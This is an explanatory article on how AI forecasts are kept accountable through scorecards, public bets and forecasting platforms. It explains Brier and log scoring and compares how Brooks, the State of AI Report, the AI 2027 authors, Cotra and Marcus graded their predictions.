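# Prediction Scorecards and Public Bets About AI: Do They Hold Forecasters to Account?

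## What are scorecards, public bets and platform questions, and how is a forecast scored?

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) come from company executives, researchers, journalists and hobbyists, and few people go back to check them. Three practices are meant to change that. A scorecard is a published list of dated predictions, each judged once its date has passed. In a public bet, two people who disagree publicly put money on the outcome. On a forecasting platform, many users give probabilities in answer to the same question, and the site grades them once the answer is known. All three practices require checkable predictions, which some of the best-known claims about AI are not.

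In March 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said he thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing essentially all of it. The claim was more specific than most, with a number and a deadline, but people still disagreed about whether it came true. Six months later, the news site The Information asked Anthropic's own chatbot, Claude, for a verdict, and the answer began "Grade: F". Amodei told Marc Benioff, chief executive of Salesforce, that within Anthropic the prediction was "absolutely true", then a moment later that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, judged the prediction false. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the lines that went into Anthropic's shared code, and 90% on a minority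 of teams, though the overall share was closer to 90% if single-use scripts were included. A year after the forecast, a technology blogger who had expected it to look laughable concluded in Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) that Amodei "wasn't exactly right" but had erred only in being too facile.

Much of this disagreement is about what the claim meant. Amodei did not say whose code he had in mind. Redwood Research took him to mean Anthropic's, which it considered the charitable reading. One reader in the forum thread *Dario Amodei* doubted that it was charitable, since companies writing routine software might use AI more than a company building something new. Amodei also gave no probability. Redwood Research guessed from "three to six months" that his median was four and a half months, and that he therefore gave the claim roughly a 65% chance of coming true by the six-month mark.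 No outcome could refute the twelve-month half of the claim, because Amodei said only that AI "may" be writing nearly all code by then.

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, used the same word when he wrote in a blog post that in 2025 "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'", which Axios' *AI agents coming soon to a workplace near you* (2025) reported. Agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own. Altman never said what would count as joining the workforce. A year later, Cal Newport wrote in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?* that this had not happened, though he granted that agents were already good at programming.

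The remedy is operationalisation, which means turning a general claim into an event that people can check, with a date and a source for the answer. The written rules for judging whether the event happened are called resolution criteria. Redwood Research supplied some for Amodei's forecast, but only after the deadline, and Amodei had never agreed to them. They covered code of the sort that Anthropic's employees write or might otherwise have written, probably measured by what they commit to the relevant repositories, and excluded synthetic data. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* set out tests in advance for a looser forecast, Anthropic's expectation of extremely capable AI by early 2027. One test is whether AI could automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. The writer still has to assume that the forecasters would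 not dispute the wording.

A much stricter example is the bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, founder of the software company Lotus, on whether a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine has shown human-level intelligence if people who converse with it in writing cannot reliably tell it from a human. He left open how long they should talk and who should judge. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the terms that Kurzweil and Kapor accepted. Each side has one member on a committee, and those two choose a third. The committee picks three judges and three human "foils". Each judge spends two hours exchanging typed messages with each foil and with the computer, which makes 24 hours of interviews in total. The computer passes if it convinces at least two of the three judges that it is human, and if its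 median rank for humanness is at least as high as that of two of the foils. The rules also define "human" in a way that bars anyone with a neural implant from serving as a foil.

Rules this precise measure only a proxy, a measurable event that stands in for the broader claim people care about. A machine could pass 24 hours of chat and still not persuade Kapor that it has human-level intelligence. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes this as the letter of a question diverging from its spirit. A proxy can still work well when it closely tracks what people care about, as credible media reports track who won an election.

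### Who writes, who judges, what is at stake

Whoever writes a scorecard usually chooses and words the predictions, and often also judges whether their own predictions came true, with no opponent to object to vague wording. They risk their reputation, and the record consists of the original list and the later verdicts, for as long as both stay online. Outsiders can also grade someone else's claims, as Daring Fireball did with Amodei's. This puts a burden on the very people who make checkable claims. Redwood Research worried that its own verdict might discourage specific predictions, and promised to go out of its way to praise executives who make them.

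In a bet, two people with opposite interests agree on the terms. Each has a reason to close loopholes the other might use, so the terms tend to get tighter before anyone signs. The bettors normally judge the result themselves. *Long Term Bets*, a blogger's account of several such wagers, matches the arrangement to the level of trust: an email confirming the terms between people who know each other, a joint investment account when there is more money or less trust, and the website Long Bets when there is very little trust. The Long Now Foundation's *Long Bets 02013 Update* (2013) describes how one user of the site posts a prediction, another challenges it, and the money eventually goes to a charity the winner chooses. The loser has already given the stake away, so losing the bet means losing only the choice of charity and some pride. The site keeps the names, the terms and each side's argument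 public.

Forecasters on a platform usually answer questions that someone else writes and judges. Any logged-in user of Metaculus, one of the largest platforms, can propose a question, and moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. Metaculus compares the resolution criteria to a legal contract, because if two careful readers interpret them differently, one will get a poor score through no fault of their own. Only the site's administrators can resolve a question, and the competition rules leave the decision to Metaculus "at its sole discretion". Besides yes and no, they can choose "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, or "annulled" when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question does not hold. Neither result counts towards anyone's score. Manifold, where users trade shares in outcomes, prefers to let whoever created the question resolve it.

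Platform users risk points, rank and, in tournaments, a share of the prize money, but not their own money. Platforms keep the fullest record of the three formats because they store every forecast and the time the user made it. By contrast, the record of the Kurzweil–Kapor bet consists of two names, a stake and a pair of essays. Barnett (2020), in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, asked Metaculus users about the same event, and by October 2025 the page showed 525 forecasters and a community prediction (the combined forecast of the site's users) of 85%.

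These practices developed separately. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) gave meteorologists at the US Weather Bureau a way to score probabilities, after decades of complaints that forecasters were "playing the system" under earlier scores. The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent 20 years testing 30,000 predictions by 300 political experts. They barely beat a chimp answering at random, according to John Kay's summary in the Financial Times, quoted in the blog post *prediction will eat itself* (2006). Stewart Brand and Kevin Kelly founded Long Bets in 2002, and *Wanna Bet?* (Baer, Baker and colleagues, 2002) presented its first wagers, including Kurzweil's, in Wired magazine. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright created Metaculus in 2015.

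Kelly calls Long Bets an "accountability mechanism" in *The Million Dollar Long Bet*. Accountability here means that people who make a forecast expect to answer for it. One hope is that this makes them better forecasters, because they think harder beforehand and learn from the result afterwards. Metaculus holds that steady feedback and practice can greatly improve accuracy. Another hope is that accountability also benefits everyone else. Kelly wrote in the same issue of Wired that public wagers "sharpen logic, filter out the halfhearted", and that they stop losers from forgetting what they said. These benefits can occur separately, since someone who keeps a private log of probabilities may become very accurate without ever influencing a debate, and a famous bet may change many minds without teaching the bettors anything about forecasting.

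### Scoring a forecast

Holding forecasters to account requires a way to measure how good their forecasts were. Suppose a forecaster gives four events probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, and only the first and fourth happen.

| Probability of yes | Outcome | Right side of 50%? | Squared gap | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | hit | 0.01 | −0.11 |
| 0.7 | no | miss | 0.49 | −1.20 |
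| 0.2 | no | hit | 0.04 | −0.22 |
| 0.6 | yes | hit | 0.16 | −0.51 |
| **Average** | | 3 of 4 | **0.175** | **−0.51** |

The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Lower is better. This forecaster gets 0.175, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25 whatever happens. (Brier's own formula adds up the gaps for "yes" and for "no", which doubles everything: the example would come to 0.35 on a scale that ends at 2.)

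A count of hits gives three out of four but doesn't show how sure the forecaster was. The one miss accounts for 0.49 of the 0.70 points of total penalty. If the forecaster had said 0.51 instead of 0.7, the Brier score would be 0.118. At 0.95 it would be 0.278, worse than saying 50% throughout. The hit count is the same in each case. Counting hits also gives forecasters no reason to state the probability they believe, since someone who believes 70% expects as many hits from saying 51% or 100%.

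A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper when every other report does worse. Counting hits is proper but not strictly proper. Some natural-looking scores are not proper at all. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a score equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. For a six on a fair die, the honest forecast of about 17% earns 0.72 on average, but a forecast of 5% earns 0.80, so the score rewards exaggeration.

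The Brier score removes that temptation, and a line of algebra is enough to see why. If someone believes the probability is p and reports q, the penalty they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term depends only on the event, so the forecaster can't change it. The term (q − p)² is the added penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p. Brier wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system by forecasting only zeros and ones "is fooling nobody but himself". For example, a person who believes 70% expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 90% and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

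The logarithmic score, or log score, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. It is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. The expected score is p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = p, so forecasters again do best by reporting the probability they believe. The log score can punish overconfidence much more heavily than the Brier score, because the Brier penalty on a single forecast can never exceed 1 and the log penalty has no limit. If the forecaster in the example had said 0.99 on the miss, the average Brier score would be 0.298 and the average log score −1.36. At 0.999, the Brier score would rise only to 0.302, while the log score would fall to −1.94. A forecaster who gave 100% and turned out wrong would score minus infinity, and no later forecast could raise their average, which is why Metaculus only accepts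 forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%.

Whether that severity is useful depends on the questions. Metaculus prefers log scores because it wants good forecasts of rare, consequential events. For such events, the difference between 1% and 0.1% matters a great deal, but it barely changes the Brier score. However, one confident mistake can outweigh a long run of sound forecasts under log scoring.

Base-2 logarithms give the same score in bits, which people sometimes use to settle informal disputes. Redwood Research interprets Amodei as having given a 35% chance of missing his six-month mark. If he missed it, a rival who had given a miss 75% would beat him by log₂(0.75/0.35), or about 1.1 bits. Redwood Research's writer, who had expected a miss, guesses they beat Amodei by "a little over 1 bit".

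An average score combines two abilities, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. The 85 rain forecasts in Brier's paper show discrimination without much calibration. When the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, it rained 7% of the time, and when they put it at 80% or more, it rained half the time. They could tell wet days from dry ones, but their probabilities were far too high. Conversely, a forecaster who says 50% for every event in a set where half occur has perfect calibration but no discrimination. Four forecasts are far too few to measure calibration or discrimination.

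Good calibration does not guarantee a good score, because some questions are close to coin flips. Metaculus notes in a review of its AI questions that a perfectly calibrated forecaster should expect a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for an event with a 90% chance, 0.21 at 70% and 0.25 at 50%. A raw score therefore means little without a baseline, a simple forecast such as "no change" or the crowd's estimate, scored on the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery describe the usual comparison, which measures how much of the distance from the baseline's score to a perfect score the forecaster has covered. Against a baseline that always forecasts 50%, the forecaster in the example has covered 30% of that distance.

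A constant 50% is an easy baseline to beat. In Brier's other example, it rained on three of the ten occasions forecast. Saying 30% every time, which takes no skill at telling the days apart, would score 0.21 on the scale used here. The real forecaster scored 0.095, which is 62% better than the constant 50% and 55% better than the constant 30%. Metaculus publishes both a Baseline score, which compares a forecaster with chance, and a Peer score, which compares the forecaster with everyone else who answered the question. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, so on an easy question a forecaster can comfortably beat chance and still do worse than the crowd.

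## What do the published prediction lists about AI show?

Most published lists of AI predictions give no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Forecasters have instead given dates, yes-or-no claims about the coming year, or whole scenarios with figures, and have had to grade each format differently.

### Dates

In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks reviewed, for the eighth time, a list of predictions he published on 1 January 2018. The list has three tables, covering self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every January until 2050, when he will be 95.

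Each prediction has one or more dates. "No earlier than 2028" means the event will not happen before 2028, "by 2026" means it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. Once a year has passed, Brooks colours the date to show whether he was accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic. He has kept the original wording and changed only his comments. In January 2026 he judged that the predictions had held up "pretty well" overall but had been a little too optimistic. Many readers in 2018 had thought them very pessimistic, and some took offence, for example, when he said that electric cars would not make up 30% of US car sales before 2027. The electric share in 2025 was below 8.5%.

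A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens too early. He would have been wrong if electric cars had reached 30% in 2024, but if they haven't reached it when 2027 arrives, he is right, even if they never do. He also predicted that people would not use cargo landed in advance on Mars before 2032, and that there would be no permanent colony there before 2036. He now thinks both dates were "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to check them off as "having been not wrong". A prediction can miss on either side only if it also has a "by" date, which fails when the event comes late. Just five of the roughly 40 predictions in his tables have both dates, and most of the others have only an earliest date.

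A list like this favours anyone who expects delays, because new technology is usually late. A "no earlier than" date is still a real test when prominent people are promising the event sooner. Several of the spaceflight dates, for example, were responses to much earlier ones given by the chief executive of SpaceX. Such a date is much less informative when nobody expected the event by then.

A prediction with a start and end date is still open to dispute if the event is vague. Brooks predicted that a generally agreed "next big thing" in AI, beyond deep learning, would emerge no earlier than 2023 and by 2027. He counts large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as that next big thing. He admits that he had no idea what it would be and was "lucky on that date". But large language models are a product of deep learning, so a strict judge could say that nothing "beyond" it has emerged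 yet.

In January 2025 Brooks added another verdict, "hemming and hawing", for cases where something seems to have happened earlier than he predicted but companies have not delivered what they promised. His main example is Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service. Nobody sits at the wheel, but *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) lists three groups of people who keep the cars going: customer agents whom passengers can call from inside the car, remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light or to turn left instead of right, and gig workers who shut doors that passengers have left open. On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and stationary Waymos blocked busy intersections. Waymo said its cars sometimes send a request for confirmation at a dark signal, and a spike in these requests had caused delays. Brooks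 concluded that Waymo did not have enough people on duty to answer them.

Brooks's score depends on this distinction. He predicted that no major US city would have a driverless taxi service with arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in a restricted area. On an ordinary reading of "driverless", Waymo already runs one, and the prediction was wrong by years. If "driverless" rules out remote help, the prediction hasn't failed yet. Brooks says he "meant really driverless", but the wording in the table doesn't make clear which reading applies.

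He handled a related prediction differently. He had said that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028, and he now counts services with remote operators as driverless, as long as no safety driver sits in the front. That makes the prediction easier to refute. He still expects to be right, because Waymo had five major cities in 2025, planned to reach ten in 2026, and would then have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. This is more persuasive than equivocating, because he defends the prediction even on the reading that favors his opponents.

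In the summer 2026 post where he relaxed that test, Brooks also dropped the long tables. He judged seven predictions before their dates had arrived. Six had "no earlier than" dates of 2027 or 2028, and he marked all six correct. Besides the taxis, they covered electric cars, city-centre bans on human drivers, robots that physically help elderly people, robots that carry parcels through the front door, and regular orbital tourism. He argued that there had been almost no visible progress on the two kinds of robot in eight years, so neither would arrive in the remaining eighteen months.

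His seventh prediction, that suborbital tourist flights would take off more than once a week by 2026, was wrong. Virgin Galactic last flew in June 2024, and in January 2026 Blue Origin paused its flights for two years. In the post, he introduces this as one of two spaceflight predictions that events had proved correct, but a few paragraphs later he concedes that he was too optimistic. It was the only early prediction with a latest date, and the only one he got wrong.

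Nineteen predictions remain, five of them marked "not in my lifetime". Brooks has also begun tracking five new predictions that run to the end of 2035, and these will be harder to grade. One is that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands", which requires someone to judge what counts as pathetic.

### Hits, partials and misses

Some of Brooks's predictions can't be judged for decades, but those in the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, are graded after a year. Each issue ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. Its authors later grade each one as a hit, a partial or a miss, and give a one-line reason. A partial means the prediction was right in direction but failed a specific condition, for instance because the predicted event happened on a different scale. By the 2026 issue, they had graded 69 predictions.

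| Year of prediction | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hits only | Partials as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
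| **Total** | **69** | **33** | **13** | **23** | **48%** | **57%** |

The latest year scores much lower when only hits count than when partials get half credit, because five of its ten predictions were partials. Some had several conditions. One said Donald Trump would issue an executive order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, but no such ruling followed. Another said opposition to data centres would sway some of the 2026 US elections. The authors graded it before the November vote, so they could not yet know the outcome.

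*AI predictions for 2027* (2026) advises readers to treat partials with suspicion, and its full list supports the advice. It gives a partial to the 2023 prediction that a generative AI company would come under investigation over misuse in the 2024 US election, with the reason "Not yet, but there's still time". A few hits are generous too. One is the 2021 prediction that a smaller model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model cited as evidence scored 89.53%, below the 90.88% it had to match, and had about a fifth of the parameters. By the paper's own definition, a threshold that was approached but not crossed earns a partial.

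They argue that 48% is better than it sounds, because most of the predictions were of unlikely events, such as a company's value passing a particular figure within a year. Someone who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen "would score well and say nothing". Many entries did predict something unlikely, such as a major machine learning conference or workshop accepting a research paper written by an AI system, which came true. But the list also includes predictions of little or no change, and these count the same when they come true. The hits include predictions that rivals would not meaningfully weaken Nvidia's position and that global AI governance would not get far beyond voluntary commitments.

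The authors also didn't say how likely they thought each prediction was. Getting 33 of 69 right is a poor result if they thought each had an 80% chance, but much better than they expected if they thought each had a 30% chance. The hit rate therefore can't show whether they were well calibrated.

The State of AI Report also breaks down the 59 predictions made up to 2024 by topic, counting partials as half. Predictions about industry, meaning products, adoption and company behaviour, scored highest, at 75% on ten predictions. Policy scored 67% on six, as did biology, safety and media on three each. Research scored 63% on sixteen, hardware 44% on eight, and geopolitics and investment 38% on four each. The State of AI Report concludes that its authors are better at predicting what technology and its builders will do than what dealmakers and governments will do. That may be true, but with only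 four predictions each, one more hit in either geopolitics or investment would have raised that topic's score to at least 50%.

The authors say that when they missed, they got the timing wrong more often than the direction. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US–China trade war. They marked it a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. They also underestimated investors' enthusiasm. They expected investment in humanoid robots to trail off, but it rose from $1.4 billion to $3 billion. Sometimes they picked the right trend but the wrong company, as when they expected Apple's research to drive AI that runs on personal devices.

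They still defend the one-year deadline, arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast". Brooks's dates for Mars are hard to defend by that standard, and so is one of their own nine predictions for 2027, which reads in full "AGI 2027." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual work a person can, and experts disagree about what would count.

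### Pace

A hit count treats an event that comes a month late the same as one that never comes. A detailed scenario allows a finer measure. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described how a fictional company called OpenBrain might automate its own programming and research and build superhuman AI during 2027. They tried to be "as concrete and quantitative as possible", with figures for test scores, revenue and computing power. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year, but their median dates were somewhat later.

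The AI Futures Project planned to wait, compare real events with its *AI 2027* scenario, estimate how fast they were moving relative to it, and then stretch or shrink the rest of the timeline accordingly. It published the first result in February 2026, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, it estimated a multiplier, where 1 means that progress is keeping pace with the scenario and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

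The multiplier compares how far a measure has moved since the scenario began with how far it was predicted to move. For example, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix bugs in real software, was predicted to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13, so a simple ratio would be about 0.2. OpenAI's annualised revenue, its latest monthly revenue times twelve, reached about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, so it was slightly ahead of pace.

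The measured pace of progress is only right if the starting point is right. Uplift, an important quantity in the scenario, is the factor by which AI speeds up AI companies' own software research. It was scored as moving at only 17% of the scenario's pace. In comments on Second Thoughts, a blog that had cited the figure, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland explained that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift in early 2025. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the scenario had uplift rising from 1.3 to 1.6, while it actually rose from 1.05 to 1.35. Both increases are 0.3, but measured from the scenario's starting point of 1.3, actual uplift rose by only 0.05, or 17% of the predicted increase. Uplift in this example is behind schedule but rising as fast as the scenario predicted.

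An error in the predicted path can also change how accurate a forecast looks. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures the "time horizon" of AI models, which is the length of task a model completes at a given success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. The AI Futures Project found that time horizons at an 80% success rate were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from its April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path on the graph it had originally shared, which contained an error.

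The authors then combined 15 predictions into a single figure by averaging within categories and then across them. This gave 58% to 66%, depending on the type of average, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Without the categories, the 15 predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which had grown mostly on schedule. The authors preferred the lower figure because they are more uncertain about what AI companies will be able to build with their computing power than about how much of it they will have. That is a sensible reason, but giving every prediction equal weight would have produced a noticeably better grade from the same data.

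The choice also changes the dates that follow from the grade. The scenario starts in April 2025, or 2025.25, and if reality moves at a fraction m of its pace, an event that the scenario places at time t should happen at

2025.25 + (t − 2025.25)/m.

In the scenario, AI automates coding at the start of 2027. If progress runs at 65% of the scenario's pace, that moves to late 2027. At 75% it moves to mid-2027, and at 84% to about the end of April. The authors thought even late 2027 was too early, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. Allowing for that slowdown, they estimated mid-2028.

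Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, graded the scenario again in August. They found that reality was moving 70% to 90% as fast as predicted, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them, and used 75% as their central figure. The rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that AI progress sped up, because the two figures cover different sets of predictions. They had dropped the test scores predicted for mid-2025 and the computing power predicted for late 2025. They also left out the Chinese companies' computing power, for lack of data, and split uplift into separate estimates for public and internal AI models. Dropping SWE-bench, where the scenario had been far too optimistic, would tend to raise the average, while dropping computing power would tend to lower it.

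Some of the change was real. Kokotajlo and Lifland had already noted on Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario. The leading company's valuation, which had been growing at 44% of the predicted pace, was close to the predicted trend by spring. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding agents had improved faster than the three had expected.

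The scenario's descriptions of events are harder to score. In February its authors judged most of them accurate, though some were already true when written and the race between US companies was closer than they had imagined. In August Lifland and colleagues called the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", very accurate and the next one, "China Wakes Up", more of a miss. As far as they knew, China had not merged its AI projects into one. Their largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI. They suspect the poll they used was a poor proxy, because it has not moved even though AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier.

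Using a single figure for pace also assumes that the world is following the scenario's path at a different speed. One reader of Second Thoughts objected that the scenario is two stories, one in which AI improves fairly normally until early 2027 and another in which it then quickly takes over most office work. Accurate predictions about the first would not show that the second is coming. Lifland responded to a similar point in the post itself, saying he expects some evidence about which view is right before AI becomes that powerful, but that it will need careful interpretation.

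Evidence of that kind arrived in November 2026, and it shows that the average had been a poor guide to the second story. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was therefore speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would be five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is rough, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If the estimate is about right, the part of the scenario that looked furthest behind in February was ahead of schedule by November, while the overall grade had risen only from 65% to 75%.

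### Probabilities

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts on the blog Planned Obsolescence come closest to records that can be graded with scoring rules. In December 2024 she made forecasts for the end of 2025 in the AI Digest survey, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses. When she compared them with the results a year later, she had overestimated AI's scores on almost every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after she answered the survey.

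She "completely bombed" the question about revenue. She predicted that the leading AI companies' annualised revenue would reach about $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. She had applied a growth rate to the survey organisers' figure of $4.5 billion for the end of 2024, and later heard that this figure should have been about $6.4 billion. With the same growth rate, the corrected figure would have given a forecast of about $24 billion, still too low but much closer. As with uplift in the AI 2027 grading, much of the error may have come from a mistaken view of the present.

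For 2026 she gave ranges as well as medians. She thinks each result has a 20% chance of falling below its range and a 20% chance of falling above it.

| Quantity at the end of 2026 | At the time of forecast | 20th percentile | Median | 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest METR time horizon at 50% success | 4 h 49 min | 15 h | 24 h | about 40 h |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $30.5bn | $60bn | $110bn | $300bn |
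| Americans naming technology as the top issue | 1% | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in points | +4.4 | −10 | +4 | +8 |

Ranges like these let readers check a forecaster's calibration on quantities. Three in five results should fall between the outer figures. If nearly all of them do, the forecaster is too cautious, and if far fewer do, the forecaster is too confident. None of these forecasts is due until 31 December 2026.

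Cotra's forecast about time horizons is already informative. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published on 20 November 2026, METR reported that public AI models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, just above her median. Such a close match is surprising because she wrote in August that the forecast had looked "clearly too conservative" by early March. METR also found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, while her median required a doubling only every five months. At METR's rate, a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in mid-January would grow to about 44 hours by the end of December, beyond her 80th percentile.

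The change of tasks may explain part of the gap. METR measured the 27 hours on new, harder tasks and the January figure on its older ones. Cotra had warned that METR would need new tasks to measure even 24 hours accurately, and that this would change what the number meant. She forecast the longest time horizon METR would report by the end of the year, so a result near 27 hours would make her forecast a good one even if AI had improved faster than she expected.

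She also made ten forecasts about specific tasks, an easier one and a harder one in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. She checked the forecasts on 13 August, with help from two AI models, in a post on Planned Obsolescence (2026).

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
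|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a festival-quality short film | Not done |
| Making games | Make a basic two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent long text game | Not done |
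| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal | Ambiguous |

The journal paper shows how much one verdict can matter. AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions in mathematics, but several people told Cotra that the agents couldn't explain their work well enough to write the paper themselves. She had mostly been thinking about the mathematics, and felt that the forecast had been "beaten in spirit". If the year had ended that day, with the visual novel counted as done and the party and the video as not done, her Brier score would have been 0.22 with the paper counted as done and 0.16 without it. A calibrated forecaster should expect a score of 0.16 from probabilities of 80% and 20%.

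Cotra concluded that AI was reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. But she was reluctant to raise her probabilities for more extreme events by the same amount. She had chosen the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI.

In January she had given a 10% chance to nearly full automation of AI research by the end of the year, and a 0.5% chance to an irreversible loss of control over AI. A list of hits and misses can't record a view like this well. Predicting a loss of control would almost certainly count as a miss, and predicting the opposite would be an easy hit but hide that she took the risk seriously. One year without a catastrophe can't show whether 0.5% was right, but the figure does show readers what she believed.

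### One event under four grading rules

Applying all four rules to the same event shows their differences most clearly. In 2023 the State of AI Report predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single AI model within a year. Nobody had done so by the deadline, so the report recorded a miss, although spending later passed that amount. The recorded miss shows that the prediction was wrong for that year, but not whether it was off by months or decades.

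If Brooks had written "no earlier than 2025", he would have been right, even if nobody had ever spent the money. That result would show that people who expected the event sooner were too optimistic. The AI 2027 method would have recorded how late the event was. If it took two years instead of one, its pace was 0.5. This measure is the most useful for guessing what comes next, as long as later events depend on the same trend.

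A probability also shows how confident the forecaster was. A forecast of 30% for the training run would have received a Brier penalty of 0.09, and a forecast of 90% a penalty of 0.81. But a probability for a single deadline can't show how late the event was. Cotra's ranges come closer to showing both, because a reader can see how far the result was from her median and how much it should surprise her.

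## Can forecasters be trusted to grade themselves?

Brooks, the State of AI Report and the AI Futures Project all graded their own predictions, and all gave some debatable grades. Comparing their grades with outsiders' grades for the same predictions helps show whether outsiders are harsher.

### Seven predictions for 2024

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of large language models, posted seven short predictions about AI on 10 March 2024. At the turn of the year, Marcus judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a "possible asterisk" for o3, a model that OpenAI had announced in December but not yet released. At Marcus's request, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, later scored the same list 3.25 out of 7.

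| Prediction | Marcus's grounds | Habryka's objection | Habryka's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7–10 GPT-4 level models | There are many such models | There were more than 20 | 0.35 |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5) | OpenAI released nothing it called GPT-5 | Reasoning models were a massive advance | 0 |
| Price wars | There is a price war | None | 1 |
| Very little moat for anyone | There is very little | The leading companies have kept their places | 0.8 |
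| No robust solution to hallucinations | There is still none | None | 1 |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | Companies adopted less than people expected | Few technologies have ever spread faster | 0 |
| Modest profits, split 7–10 ways | Most AI companies lost money | Nvidia's profits were enormous | 0.1 |

(A moat is an advantage that protects a company from competitors, and hallucinations are falsehoods that a model presents as fact.)

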